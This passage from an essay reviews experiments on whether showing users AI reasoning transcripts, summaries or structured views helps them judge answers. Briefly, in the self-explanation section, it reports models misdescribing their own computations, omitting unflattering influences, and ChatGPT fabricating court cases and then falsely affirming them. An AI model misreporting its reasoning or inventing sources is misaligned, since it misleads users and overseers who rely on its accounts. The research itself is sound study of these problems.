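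The other difference is the button that reveals the model's answer. Fernandes and colleagues added it so that people would read the transcript and perhaps form their own view before seeing the answer. They argue that this should have helped, which would make the drop in scores more striking. That is plausible, but they did not test the button separately, and it could also have led some participants to guess the answer from a confusing transcript instead of revealing it.

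Comparing the summary with the answer alone avoids both problems, because both groups used GPT-5 and neither had a button. The remaining difference is that the two groups that saw reasoning answered three extra questions about the reasoning after each problem and could write comments. This may explain some of the extra time and physical demand. The summary group had the longest sessions, although it had less to read than the raw-transcript group.

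Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, isolated the effect of length better, though with much shorter texts. They had 179 people estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. The explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, 24 to 34 words, or just 9 words stating the answer and how sure the model was. Different people saw the same question and answer with explanations of different lengths, so harder questions could not explain the result.

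Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, they scored 0.54 with the longest explanations and 0.57 with the shortest. Older models wrote these explanations after answering, so the result may not extend to transcripts of thousands of words. In the LSAT experiment, people trusted the model almost equally whether they saw the raw transcript or the summary, which suggests that extra length does not raise trust indefinitely.

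A medium length might be best, but the evidence for this is weak. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people to judge 15 model-written analyses of 42 to 150 words. When the model was wrong, people recognised this an estimated 54% of the time with medium-length texts, compared with 25% for short ones and 31% for long ones. But each text came in only one length, and only seven of them were wrong, so the medium-length texts may have contained mistakes that were easier to spot.

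### When reading the transcript is the task

People who have to read and rate a raw transcript do report that it is hard work. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of reasoning text for questions about which events happened at the same time:

- raw transcripts from DeepSeek-R1
- summaries of those transcripts, which another model wrote in under 100 words
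- after-the-fact explanations by the same summarising model
- short, correct steps that a conventional program produced by picking out the relevant facts.

They first trained four smaller models on each kind of text. Three of the four answered most accurately when trained on the raw transcripts. Then they showed each kind to 25 people, who read five examples and rated them.

| Rating | Raw transcript | Summary | After-the-fact explanation | Program-written steps |
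|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understood the reasoning" (1–5) | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but values such as 4.65 look more like averages. The raw transcripts received the worst rating in every row, although their score for understanding was above the midpoint of 3. The program-written steps were among the easiest for people to follow but were also among the least useful for training. A developer may therefore have good reason to generate long transcripts and show users something else.

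These results seem to conflict with the LSAT experiment, where people who saw raw transcripts reported less frustration than those who saw only answers. The difference in tasks probably explains this. Bhambri and colleagues asked people to judge the transcript itself, which required reading it. LSAT participants were trying to answer a question and could skim the transcript or skip to the answer. A product team that asks people to rate transcripts may therefore find a burden that ordinary users avoid by not reading them.

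The ratings also do not test comprehension. Bhambri and colleagues asked people whether they understood the reasoning but did not have them explain or use it. They conclude that transcripts should serve only to improve models, and that developers should write separate explanations for users. The ratings support making raw transcripts easier to read, but they do not show that people learn more from separate explanations.

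### Does structure help?

Felder and colleagues did test comprehension, including whether readers could describe the model's plan. They built ReTrace, a program that turns a raw DeepSeek-R1 transcript into either of two interactive displays. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, groups the transcript's steps into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it, and writes a short summary of each phase. One display shows the phases as blocks, and the other shows them along a timeline. Readers can click through either one to the original text.

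Eighteen people each studied three transcripts, one as plain text and one in each display. The problems were a sum about selling hair clips, a question about dates in a medieval war, and a logic puzzle about four houses. The researchers varied which problem appeared in which format. Two researchers marked the participants' summaries of the model's strategy without knowing the format.

| | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
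|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of strategy summary, 0–2 (median) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of steps spent on checking (median, percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Judged the answer's correctness accurately | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Workload (median) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Ease, 1–7 (median) | 4 | 5 | 6 |

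Participants summarised the strategy better with the structured displays, which is the most relevant result. One participant compared the plain transcript to "a book without chapters". Participants with the structured displays also estimated the share of checking much better, but this is less impressive because both displays charted that share, while participants with the plain text had to work it out.

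Structure did not help with everything. Fewer people using the timeline than using plain text found the point where the model became confident. People were not significantly faster with either display, and the problems were so easy that almost everyone could tell whether the answer was right. The displays added summaries that the plain text lacked, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of structure from that of a summary.

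A larger experiment found that interactive displays helped people spot mistakes. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave each of 125 students worked solutions to school maths problems, either as plain text or in one of three interactive formats. The researchers generated all four formats from the same underlying steps. Students identified the faulty step 66.1% of the time with plain text and between 79.3% and 85.2% of the time with the interactive formats.

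They also judged more solutions correctly, 80.6% to 85.6% compared with 73.5%. That figure is harder to interpret because nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%. The solutions had only four to seven steps, so they resembled textbook answers more than raw transcripts. The interactive formats also included colour coding and a summary of the problem, and the experiment does not show which feature helped.

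Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found no such benefit from a format in which each step stated its goal, assumptions and result, so that a reader could check it without looking back. The 37 people who used this format rated it easier and more useful than the 43 people who read ordinary step-by-step working rated theirs. But they judged 62% of the model's answers correctly, compared with 68% for the other group, a difference small enough to be chance.

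Making every step self-contained also roughly tripled the length of the text, which Schröppel suggests may have cancelled out the benefit. ReTrace reduced the amount of text in view by hiding the original steps until readers asked for them. Structure may help most when it lets people read less. The Schröppel experiment also gives a reason not to choose a format by its ratings, as did the plan-first format in the earlier study by Lim and colleagues.

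### How to run the comparison

A team deciding what to show its users can design a better test by avoiding the weaknesses of these experiments. The test needs problems that resemble the users' own work and have known answers, including some the model gets wrong.

1. **Save one run per problem.** Keep the raw transcript and the final answer, and make every version from that run. Using one model for the transcript and another for the summary would repeat the main fault in the LSAT experiment.
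2. **Make four versions.** Show the answer alone, the answer with the raw transcript, the answer with a summary, and the answer with a structured view that opens to the original text. Check the summary and the structured view against the raw transcript, since a model that writes or groups them can make mistakes.
3. **Keep everything else the same.** Reveal the answer at the same point in every version, allow the same follow-up questions, and ask for the same ratings. If one version asks readers for their own answer first, all of them should. Rotate the versions so that each problem appears in all four, as Steyvers and colleagues did with their explanations.
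4. **Record performance and self-assessment.** Note each answer, the reader's confidence in it and the time taken. At the end, ask how many answers the reader thinks were right. Collect the six workload ratings too, and report them separately as well as averaged.
5. **Test comprehension separately.** Ask a different group to describe the model's plan and find particular steps, and have markers score the replies without knowing the version. People who expect such questions will read more closely than ordinary users, so putting them in the main test would distort its results.

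The number of people matters as well. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between two separate groups, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people. In the LSAT experiment, σ was about 1.46 problems. Detecting a difference of half a problem in ten would take about 16 × 2.13 / 0.25, or 136 people per group. Having each person use every version usually reduces this number, because differences in ability between people matter less.

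| Result | What to show |
|---|---|
| Reasoning improves neither scores nor self-assessment | The answer alone, with the reasoning available on request |
| A summary improves scores or self-assessment, and longer versions add nothing | The summary |
| A structured view improves comprehension beyond the summary, and scores do not fall | The structured view, for people who need to inspect the reasoning |
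| Only ratings of ease, enjoyment or trust improve | No change on this evidence, because readers like the version more but do no better with it |

By these rules, the LSAT experiment favours showing only the answer to people solving that kind of problem. The summary did not improve their scores or their self-assessment, and it raised their trust without giving them a reason for it. The ReTrace results suggest that a structured view is better for someone auditing how a model works, but the study used only 18 people and three easy problems, which is too few to be sure.

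A user can try a smaller version with 20 old questions whose answers they can look up but do not remember. They answer ten with the reasoning panel open and ten with it closed and, before checking, write down how many they think they got right in each set. With so few questions, a difference of one or two right answers between the sets means little. The gap between expected and actual scores may be easier to see, since the LSAT participants overestimated their scores by about two problems in ten.

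## Measure whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones

The accounts of MYCIN report no test of whether physicians could use rule traces to catch wrong advice. Researchers have now run such tests with language models. The most direct one suggests that raw transcripts may help people a little, although the paper's abstract concludes the opposite. Experiments with physicians show clearer gains in accuracy, but those physicians mostly read material other than reasoning transcripts.

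### Why trust ratings cannot settle the question

High trust in an assistant is good only if the assistant is right. In the LSAT experiment, people who saw raw transcripts trusted the assistant more than people who saw only answers, but they solved fewer problems.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared people's trust in a model with their ability to spot bad reasoning. Each of the 800 participants saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, along with a model's step-by-step argument about whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers had edited some of the arguments to leave out a step, add a contradiction or invent a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

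| Argument | Participants who reported an error | Trust, 1–7 |
|---|---|---|
| No inserted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Trust ratings fell when the reasoning was worse, so they carry some information about its quality. But they mostly followed agreement with the verdict (correlation 0.82), and their correlation with reporting an error was −0.45. Park and colleagues conclude that people trust what they already agree with. That may be right, but people who notice an error also have good reason to agree less and trust less, which would produce similar correlations.

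In their test of wording, confident phrases such as "without doubt" lowered by about 39% the odds that a participant would report an error, compared with neutral wording, but left trust unchanged. A company that measured only trust would have missed this effect. The estimate covers both sound and flawed arguments, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms.

### Four outcomes and what to calculate from them

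A better test shows people a mixture of right and wrong answers and asks them to accept or reject each one. Every judgement then falls into one of four cells:

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader accepts it** | *a* | *b* |
| **Reader rejects it** | *c* | *d* |

Researchers calculate several rates from these counts:

- **Recall** is *a*/(*a* + *c*), the share of right answers that the reader accepts.
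- **The overreliance rate** is *b*/(*b* + *d*), the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts.
- **Precision** is *a*/(*a* + *b*), the share of accepted answers that are right.
- **False trust** is *b*/(*a* + *b*), the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It equals 1 minus precision.

Suppose Ann judges 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and accepts 80 of the right and 60 of the wrong. Her recall is 80% and her overreliance rate is 60%. Of the 140 answers she accepts, 60 are wrong, so her false trust is 43%. Ben is more sceptical and accepts 60 right answers and 37 wrong ones, so his false trust is lower, at 37/97, or 38%.

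Ben has not necessarily judged any better than Ann, because he also threw away 20 more right answers. To compare them, researchers need a measure of discrimination that allows for how willing each person is to accept answers in general. The usual one is called *d*-prime:

$$d' = z\!\left(\frac{a}{a+c}\right) - z\!\left(\frac{b}{b+d}\right)$$

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often scores 0, and someone who accepts 84% of the right ones and 16% of the wrong ones scores about 2. Ann and Ben both score 0.59, so they are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones and differ only in how readily they accept answers.

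False trust also depends on how often the model is right. If Ann judged 180 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and accepted each kind at the same rates as before, she would accept 144 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Her false trust would fall from 43% to 8%, though she would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A low figure for false trust therefore means little unless the model's accuracy is reported with it.

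### Five ways to present the same answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used this design to compare the kinds of text that products display. They assigned 25 high-school graduates to each of five conditions. Each person judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Four of the answers were correct and four were incorrect.

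The researchers wanted people who could follow a scientific argument but could not easily solve the problems themselves. Otherwise participants could have checked the answers without using the explanations. Each participant saw the same four problems, plus four drawn at random from a larger set. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

One problem asked for the value of

$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\frac{x^2\cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx .$$

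DeepSeek-R1 chose π²/4 − 2, which is right. What participants saw besides the problem and this answer depended on their condition:

1. **Answer only:** nothing else.
2. **Raw transcript:** the model's full working, in which it recalls a symmetry rule that removes the *e*ˣ, doubts the rule, derives it again and then finishes the calculation.
3. **Transcript summary:** a version of that working in under 250 words, which GPT-4o-mini wrote.
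4. **Argument for:** an after-the-fact explanation from DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers had told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't.
5. **Arguments for and against:** reasons from the same model why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

The arguments against this answer list mistakes that someone could make, such as getting a sign wrong in the integration. They do not identify a mistake in the solution, which had none.

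The results are easiest to compare as the percentages of right and wrong answers that people accepted. The *d*′ values below are calculated from the paper's published rates.

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60 | 54 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Raw transcript | 75 | 54 | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Transcript summary | 66 | 51 | 43.6% | 0.39 |
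| Argument for | 74 | 58 | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 | 40.9% | 0.54 |

The paper also gives precision and recall, apparently from slightly fewer responses. These imply that readers accepted about 61% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones when shown the answer only, and 76% and 55% when shown the raw transcript. With these figures, *d*′ rises to about 0.19 for the answer only and hardly changes for the raw transcript or for the arguments for and against.

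These numbers don't fit the abstract, which calls raw transcripts and after-the-fact explanations "persuasive but not informative" because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. People with the raw transcript accepted 15 more right answers per 100 than people with the answer only, and no more wrong ones. False trust was highest with the answer alone, as a footnote acknowledges, but the introduction states that transcripts significantly increased it compared with the answer alone.

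Measured by *d*′, people told right answers from wrong ones just as well with the raw transcript as with the arguments for and against, although Palod and colleagues single out the arguments as the only condition that really improved this ability. People accepted answers more readily with the raw transcript (64.5% of the time) than with the arguments (57.3%). The lower acceptance rate is still a reason to prefer the arguments when accepting a wrong answer would do much more harm than rejecting a right one.

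### How much the experiment can show

With about 25 people per condition, all of these comparisons are uncertain. From the published counts, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement in *d*′ from showing the raw transcript rather than only the answer is roughly −0.1 to 0.9, so the transcript may have helped a lot or not at all. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats each judgement as independent although each person made eight. The transcript may also have increased overreliance, since the interval for the change in wrong answers accepted runs from about 14 fewer per 100 to 14 more.

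The paper's significance tests do not resolve this. They compare each of the other conditions with the arguments for and against, so none of them compares the raw transcript with the answer only. They produced these results:

- People judged more accurately with the arguments for and against than with the answer only, 60.4% to 53.1% (*p* = 0.032). But a simpler comparison of the same percentages gives an interval from −2.6 to 17.0 points, which includes zero.
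- The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times higher with the one-sided argument than with both sides (*p* = 0.017).
- For the raw transcript, the same ratio was 1.40, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.139). Accuracy was almost identical to that with the arguments for and against.

The second result supports the paper's warning about after-the-fact explanations that only defend the answer. The first result is weaker, because the paper reports 15 such comparisons and one of them could easily reach that level by chance. People judged as accurately with the raw transcript (60.5%) as with the arguments for and against, so any case that those arguments work better than the answer alone applies almost equally to the transcript.

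After each judgement, participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the raw transcripts. These ratings are the wrong way round, because a different model wrote the arguments after the answer existed, so only the transcripts could be a record of how the original model reached it.

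When participants called a transcript helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they called it unhelpful, those figures were 35.6% and 66.7%. Finding a transcript helpful was therefore a poor sign that the answer was right. However, participants rated the transcript after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

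### A right answer with faulty reasoning

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied the reasoning but kept the answer the same. They gave 68 people six factual questions each, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Both versions of the reasoning ended with the correct answer, no, but the sound version placed Miami in Florida, on the Atlantic, while the flawed version began by placing it in California.

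Half of the six arguments were flawed. The researchers ended some of them with a sentence, written in the model's voice, that expressed either strong certainty or some hesitation about the reasoning. One group saw the reasoning with the answer, another saw it after a short delay, and a third had to press a button to see it.

| | Accepted the answer | Trust in the information, 1–5 | Confidence in own decision, 1–7 |
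|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 94% | 4.09 | 5.77 |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% | 3.81 | 5.47 |
| "Certain" sentence | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
| No such sentence | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
| "Hesitant" sentence | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |

People responded to the quality of the reasoning, but a single sentence expressing certainty or hesitation made at least as much difference as a factual error, even though it contained no information about the question. The certain and hesitant versions differed by 12 percentage points, compared with 8 for sound and flawed reasoning.

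Participants said they used the reasoning to check the answer, and some became wary when the two did not match. Such checking is generally sensible, but in the Miami example it could only have led them to reject a right answer. The experiment therefore shows what sways people, but it cannot measure false trust or how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, because it did not pair the reasoning with a mix of right and wrong answers.

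The timing made no significant difference, with acceptance between 88% and 95% in the three groups. Each group had only 22 or 23 people, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The study therefore doesn't show that a company can hide its reasoning panel behind a button without affecting acceptance.

### Physicians and cited sources

MYCIN was intended for physicians, who, unlike Palod's participants, can often judge a case without the program. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer from a system called CORA and could change their own.

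CORA searches guidelines and textbooks and gives an answer with the passages it relied on. It displayed no reasoning, so the study can't show whether transcripts help physicians. It does show how physicians use evidence that comes with an answer.

Physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The study had no group that reconsidered without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the question.

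The physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and these ratings were closely related to what they did next.

| | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

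Passages that appeared to support CORA's answer helped physicians when the answer was right and misled them when it was wrong. A passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues suspect that such passages make a wrong answer look as if someone had checked it.

The second row is based on only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not control which passages seemed supportive, and physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the wrong answer plausible may have read the passages more generously, so the passages may not have caused the mistake.

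### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

The best evidence for step-by-step text is in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The study had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions. One group of 24 worked without AI, and the others each saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

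| | Diagnosis with little or no explanation | Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length, words | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| GPT-4's diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Gain over working without AI, percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed right advice | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
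| Followed wrong advice | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two rows depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations did best, 7.2 points ahead of those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2).

Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists getting better at noticing when GPT-4 was wrong. The last row supports that explanation only when step-by-step explanations are compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step explanations as with a bare diagnosis, but they were more willing to follow right advice. Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern for raw transcripts.

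The step-by-step group also received better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason in steps raised its accuracy from 15 to 16 cases out of 20. One extra right diagnosis could account for up to about 5 of the 7.2 points. On cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the explanations made no significant difference to the radiologists' accuracy, which was 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis.

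That analysis leaves out the cases where the formats differed most, and a regression on all 20 cases that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the step-by-step text (*p* = 0.016). The advantage may well be real, but it is probably smaller than the main figure suggests. The radiologists also read short explanations that GPT-4 wrote on request, not raw transcripts from a reasoning model.

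A persuasive explanation can also lead experienced readers to accept a wrong answer. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a study that Jiyoung Song and colleagues published in August 2026. Ten readers assessed 100 chest cases with help from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. When the explanations were better, readers had 21% lower odds of rejecting a right suggestion and 71% higher odds of accepting a wrong one. In one case, a model mistook a tumour of the lung's lining for a different cancer and argued for it well, and four out of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis.

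Greater expertise was associated with 46% lower odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. This fits the idea that experts can check an explanation against the scan, but ten readers are too few to conclude much about experts in general.

Earlier research gives further reason not to treat explanations as a safeguard. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the recommendations came with visual explanations.

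### When a transcript is likely to help

How much a transcript helps depends on what the reader already knows. Palod's participants who said they could not solve a problem were right 46.7% of the time with the answer only and 58.9% with the raw transcript. Those who said they knew the answer immediately were right 80.0% of the time with the answer only and 63.6% with the transcript. The second comparison rests on few responses, but it makes sense that someone who can already solve a problem gains little from seeing a model's working. The reader most likely to benefit can recognise a bad step but doesn't already have the answer.

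The model's accuracy matters because readers also reject right answers. Let *q* be the share of answers that are right, *H* the share of right answers that a reader accepts, and *F* the share of wrong ones. The reader then judges correctly a proportion

$$qH + (1-q)(1-F)$$

of the time, whereas someone who accepts everything is correct a proportion *q* of the time. With the raw transcript, *H* was 0.75 and *F* was 0.54. At *q* = 0.5, as in the experiment, this gives 60.5% for the reader and 50% for accepting everything. At *q* = 0.9, it gives 72.1% and 90%.

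If the acceptance rates stayed the same, these readers would make fewer mistakes by accepting every answer once the model was right more than about 65% of the time. People would probably accept more answers from a better model. But the dermatology physicians would also have made fewer mistakes by accepting every answer, since 82.6% of their final answers were right and the published counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time.

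When a model is right 90% of the time, a reader makes fewer mistakes than someone who accepts every answer only if they reject wrong answers at more than nine times the rate they reject right ones. Palod's participants who had the raw transcript rejected 46% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, which is less than twice the rate. As models improve, reading their transcripts becomes a less effective way to find the few remaining errors, unless readers become much better at it. Counting mistakes is not always the right standard, however, because a physician may reasonably reject several right suggestions to avoid one dangerous error.

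Checking the answer independently can help far more. According to Lim and colleagues, Fok and Weld found that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people verify it only when doing so takes little effort. Palod's experiment deliberately made checking difficult. Outside the experiment, anyone unsure about the integral could evaluate it numerically with a calculator in less time than it takes to read the transcript. The result is about 0.47, which matches only the option π²/4 − 2.

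## Let the user ask questions back

Explanations often fail at the first attempt because the reader doesn't know a word or wants a different kind of reason. A printout can't respond to that, and MYCIN interpreted each WHY or HOW command in one fixed way. Moore and Swartout (1989) argued in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* that explanation requires a dialogue in which the program can clarify what the user has misunderstood. With Cécile Paris, they worked on a program that could respond sensibly when a user asked "Huh?".

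Language models respond easily to "Huh?", but they do so by writing new text, while the older program worked from a stored record of what it had been trying to explain. How much this difference matters depends on what the user asks about.

### How a 1980s program repaired an explanation

The researchers began by studying how people explain things to each other. In *Planning Text for Advisory Dialogues*, Moore and Paris print a conversation between a teaching assistant and a student who can't write a procedure that swaps two values in the programming language C. The assistant says that C is "call-by-value", meaning that a procedure works on a copy of the value it receives. When the student asks what call-by-value is, the assistant has already tried a definition, so she gives an example in which a variable holds 3, a procedure adds 1 to its copy, and the variable still holds 3.

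Moore and Paris think she was right to give a general definition before an example. A definition covers many cases at once, while an example leaves the listener to work out the general point. But she could switch at the right moment only because she remembered what she had already tried.

Their planner, the part of the program that composed explanations, had a similar memory. Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, shows it at work in the Program Enhancement Advisor (PEA), which suggested improvements to programs written in LISP. A user wants a program that is easier to maintain, and PEA finds a place where the command SETF should replace SETQ. Both commands store a value, but SETF can store it in more kinds of place. The conversation develops as follows:

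1. PEA gives the planner a goal, which is that the user should want to make the replacement.
2. The planner searches a library of explanation strategies for ones that could achieve the goal. It chooses between them by considering what the user knows, what the conversation has covered and how specific each strategy is. Here it chooses to recommend the change, with persuasion and instructions as optional extras. It leaves out the extras, so PEA prints a single sentence.
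3. The user types "Why?", which gives the planner the goal of persuading the user. One strategy is to connect the change to something the user wants. A record of how PEA was built lists six goals that the replacement serves. The user evidently shares two of them, improving the program and making it easier to maintain, and the planner picks the more specific one. PEA replies that the replacement makes the program easier to maintain.
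4. The planner saves its plan for this reply. The plan records the purpose of each part, how the parts are related, any assumptions about what the user knows, and other strategies that it could have used.
5. The user types "Why?" again. MYCIN would have moved up to the higher goal and explained why it wanted the program to be easier to maintain. Most people would be asking about the last thing PEA said, and the saved plan identifies it. PEA therefore explains that SETF helps because it has a more general use.
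6. That reply contains the term "generalized variable". The user asks what it means, reads PEA's definition and types "Huh?". The saved plan shows that PEA has just tried a definition, so the planner keeps the same goal and gives examples instead.

According to Moore and Paris, a copy of the conversation would not have been enough for this, because the same words can serve different purposes. PEA might contrast SETQ with SETF to persuade the user to switch, to help the user tell them apart, or to define one by comparison with the other. If the contrast fails, the right repair depends on its purpose. An expert's opinion might convince a doubtful user, but it won't help someone who doesn't understand the term.

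There is little evidence that this helped users. Paris lists prototypes for programming, network faults and cardiac care, along with several other groups that adopted the planner, but she gives no measure of how much better users understood the advice.

### What carries over to language models

Interpreting the user's questions was a serious obstacle at the time. Moore and Swartout's *Pointing* (1990) explains that follow-up questions often refer to both the explanation and its subject, so they let users point at the text they wanted PEA to clarify. A language model can usually interpret the question without this help, although pointing is still a convenient way to pick out one step in a long transcript.

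*Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) lists qualities a good explanation program needs. Four of them show what has changed.

| Requirement | The 1980s planner | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness: answer follow-ups and try again | Yes, where it had a suitable strategy | Yes, for almost any wording |
| Flexibility: explain the same thing in several ways | From its library of strategies | By generating new text |
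| Sensitivity: allow for the user and earlier replies | From a model of the user and its saved plans | From the conversation so far |
| Fidelity: reflect the system's real knowledge and reasoning | By building the text from the knowledge used to solve the problem | No guarantee |

A language model has no saved plan, so it has to infer the purpose of its earlier sentences from the text, much as another reader would. This is often good enough. If someone doesn't follow a definition, a clear example helps them even if the model is wrong about why it included the definition.

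A manual can answer "Why is SETF more general?" because the question is about programming. Answering "Why did you recommend SETF?" requires a record of how the system reached its recommendation, or an experiment on the system. A user may type only "Why?" for either question, and a fluent reply won't show which one the model has answered.

### What a model can report about its own answer

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model's account of its own output does not explain how it produced that output. The model produces the explanation the same way it produced the output, by predicting one token after another. To describe how the output came about, the explanation would need information about the calculation behind it, such as which parameters or internal activity were involved. If the model can't consult this information, the explanation can't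 reflect it. Asking for the answer and the explanation together doesn't change this, because the explanation is still predicted text.

He illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, it answered more confidently, saying that the case was real and appeared in legal databases, but gave no new evidence.

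Sarkar's argument assumes that the model has no access to the earlier calculation, which is not entirely true. When a model writes E in the same conversation, it also draws on internal results that it computed for the earlier text, including O, so it may have some information about how it produced O. Sarkar himself cites a study by Huang and colleagues in which models' own accounts of which parts of the input mattered performed about as well as LIME, a standard method that tests this by altering the input. Experiments are needed to determine how much models can report.

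The experiments described earlier give little reason to rely on such reports. Claude 3.5 Haiku incorrectly described how it had added two numbers. When Hao and colleagues inserted a reason into models' transcripts, the models often failed to mention it.

That experiment also suggests that access to the reason is only part of the problem. All three models gave the inserted reason far more often when it was plausible than when it was extreme. Both kinds of reason were plain text in the same place, so neither should have been harder to find. The models were apparently less likely to report a reason that sounded bad.

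A model can also report an influence that did not exist. In Mehta's study, models reported hints in questions that contained none. A "yes" is therefore weak evidence on its own, but a user can test it by removing the supposed influence and asking again.

Sarkar would keep these replies but change how assistants present them. An assistant could state that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer. He points out that someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula mainly needs to know what the formula does, not how the model produced it. The experiment by Palod and colleagues gives this proposal some support, because arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as raw transcripts did.

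### Talking to a chatbot about another model

The case for dialogue is stronger when a chatbot explains something other than itself. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such dialogue with 60 people who had not been involved in research on explaining AI. Each saw a display that marked which parts of a picture had led an image classifier to its label. Twenty people discussed the display with EMCEE, a chatbot trained for the purpose, and 20 with LLaVA-1.5, the general model the researchers had used to build EMCEE. The other 20 studied the material alone for 15 minutes.

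Before and after, participants tried to identify the most accurate of three classifiers from their explanations. All three gave the pictures the same labels, so participants couldn't use the labels to tell them apart. Participants' accuracy changed by different amounts in the three groups (*p* = 0.007), and the EMCEE group did best.

The overall result is more convincing than the results for individual displays, because the experiment used four kinds of display and had only five people for each combination of display and group. With one display, accuracy fell from 36% to 32% among people who studied alone and rose from 36% to 44% among those who talked to LLaVA-1.5. Guessing would give 33%. Each person made five choices, so the rise from 36% to 44% is just two more correct choices out of 25.

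The design also favoured explanation, because Zhang and colleagues chose pictures for which the better classifiers had more sensible explanations. People who understood the displays could therefore pick the better classifier. That was reasonable for measuring comprehension, but it doesn't show what happens when an explanation is misleading. The researchers also counted higher trust as an improvement, so the study can't show whether conversation increases overreliance.

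The LSAT experiment offers only indirect evidence on this. All three groups could ask follow-up questions and still overestimated their scores, so being able to ask evidently didn't prevent overconfidence. But because every group had the chat window, the experiment can't show whether it reduced or increased overconfidence. To find out, researchers would need to give the same right and wrong advice to people who can ask follow-up questions and people who can't, and count how much of each kind of advice they accept.

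### Editing the reasoning instead of asking about it

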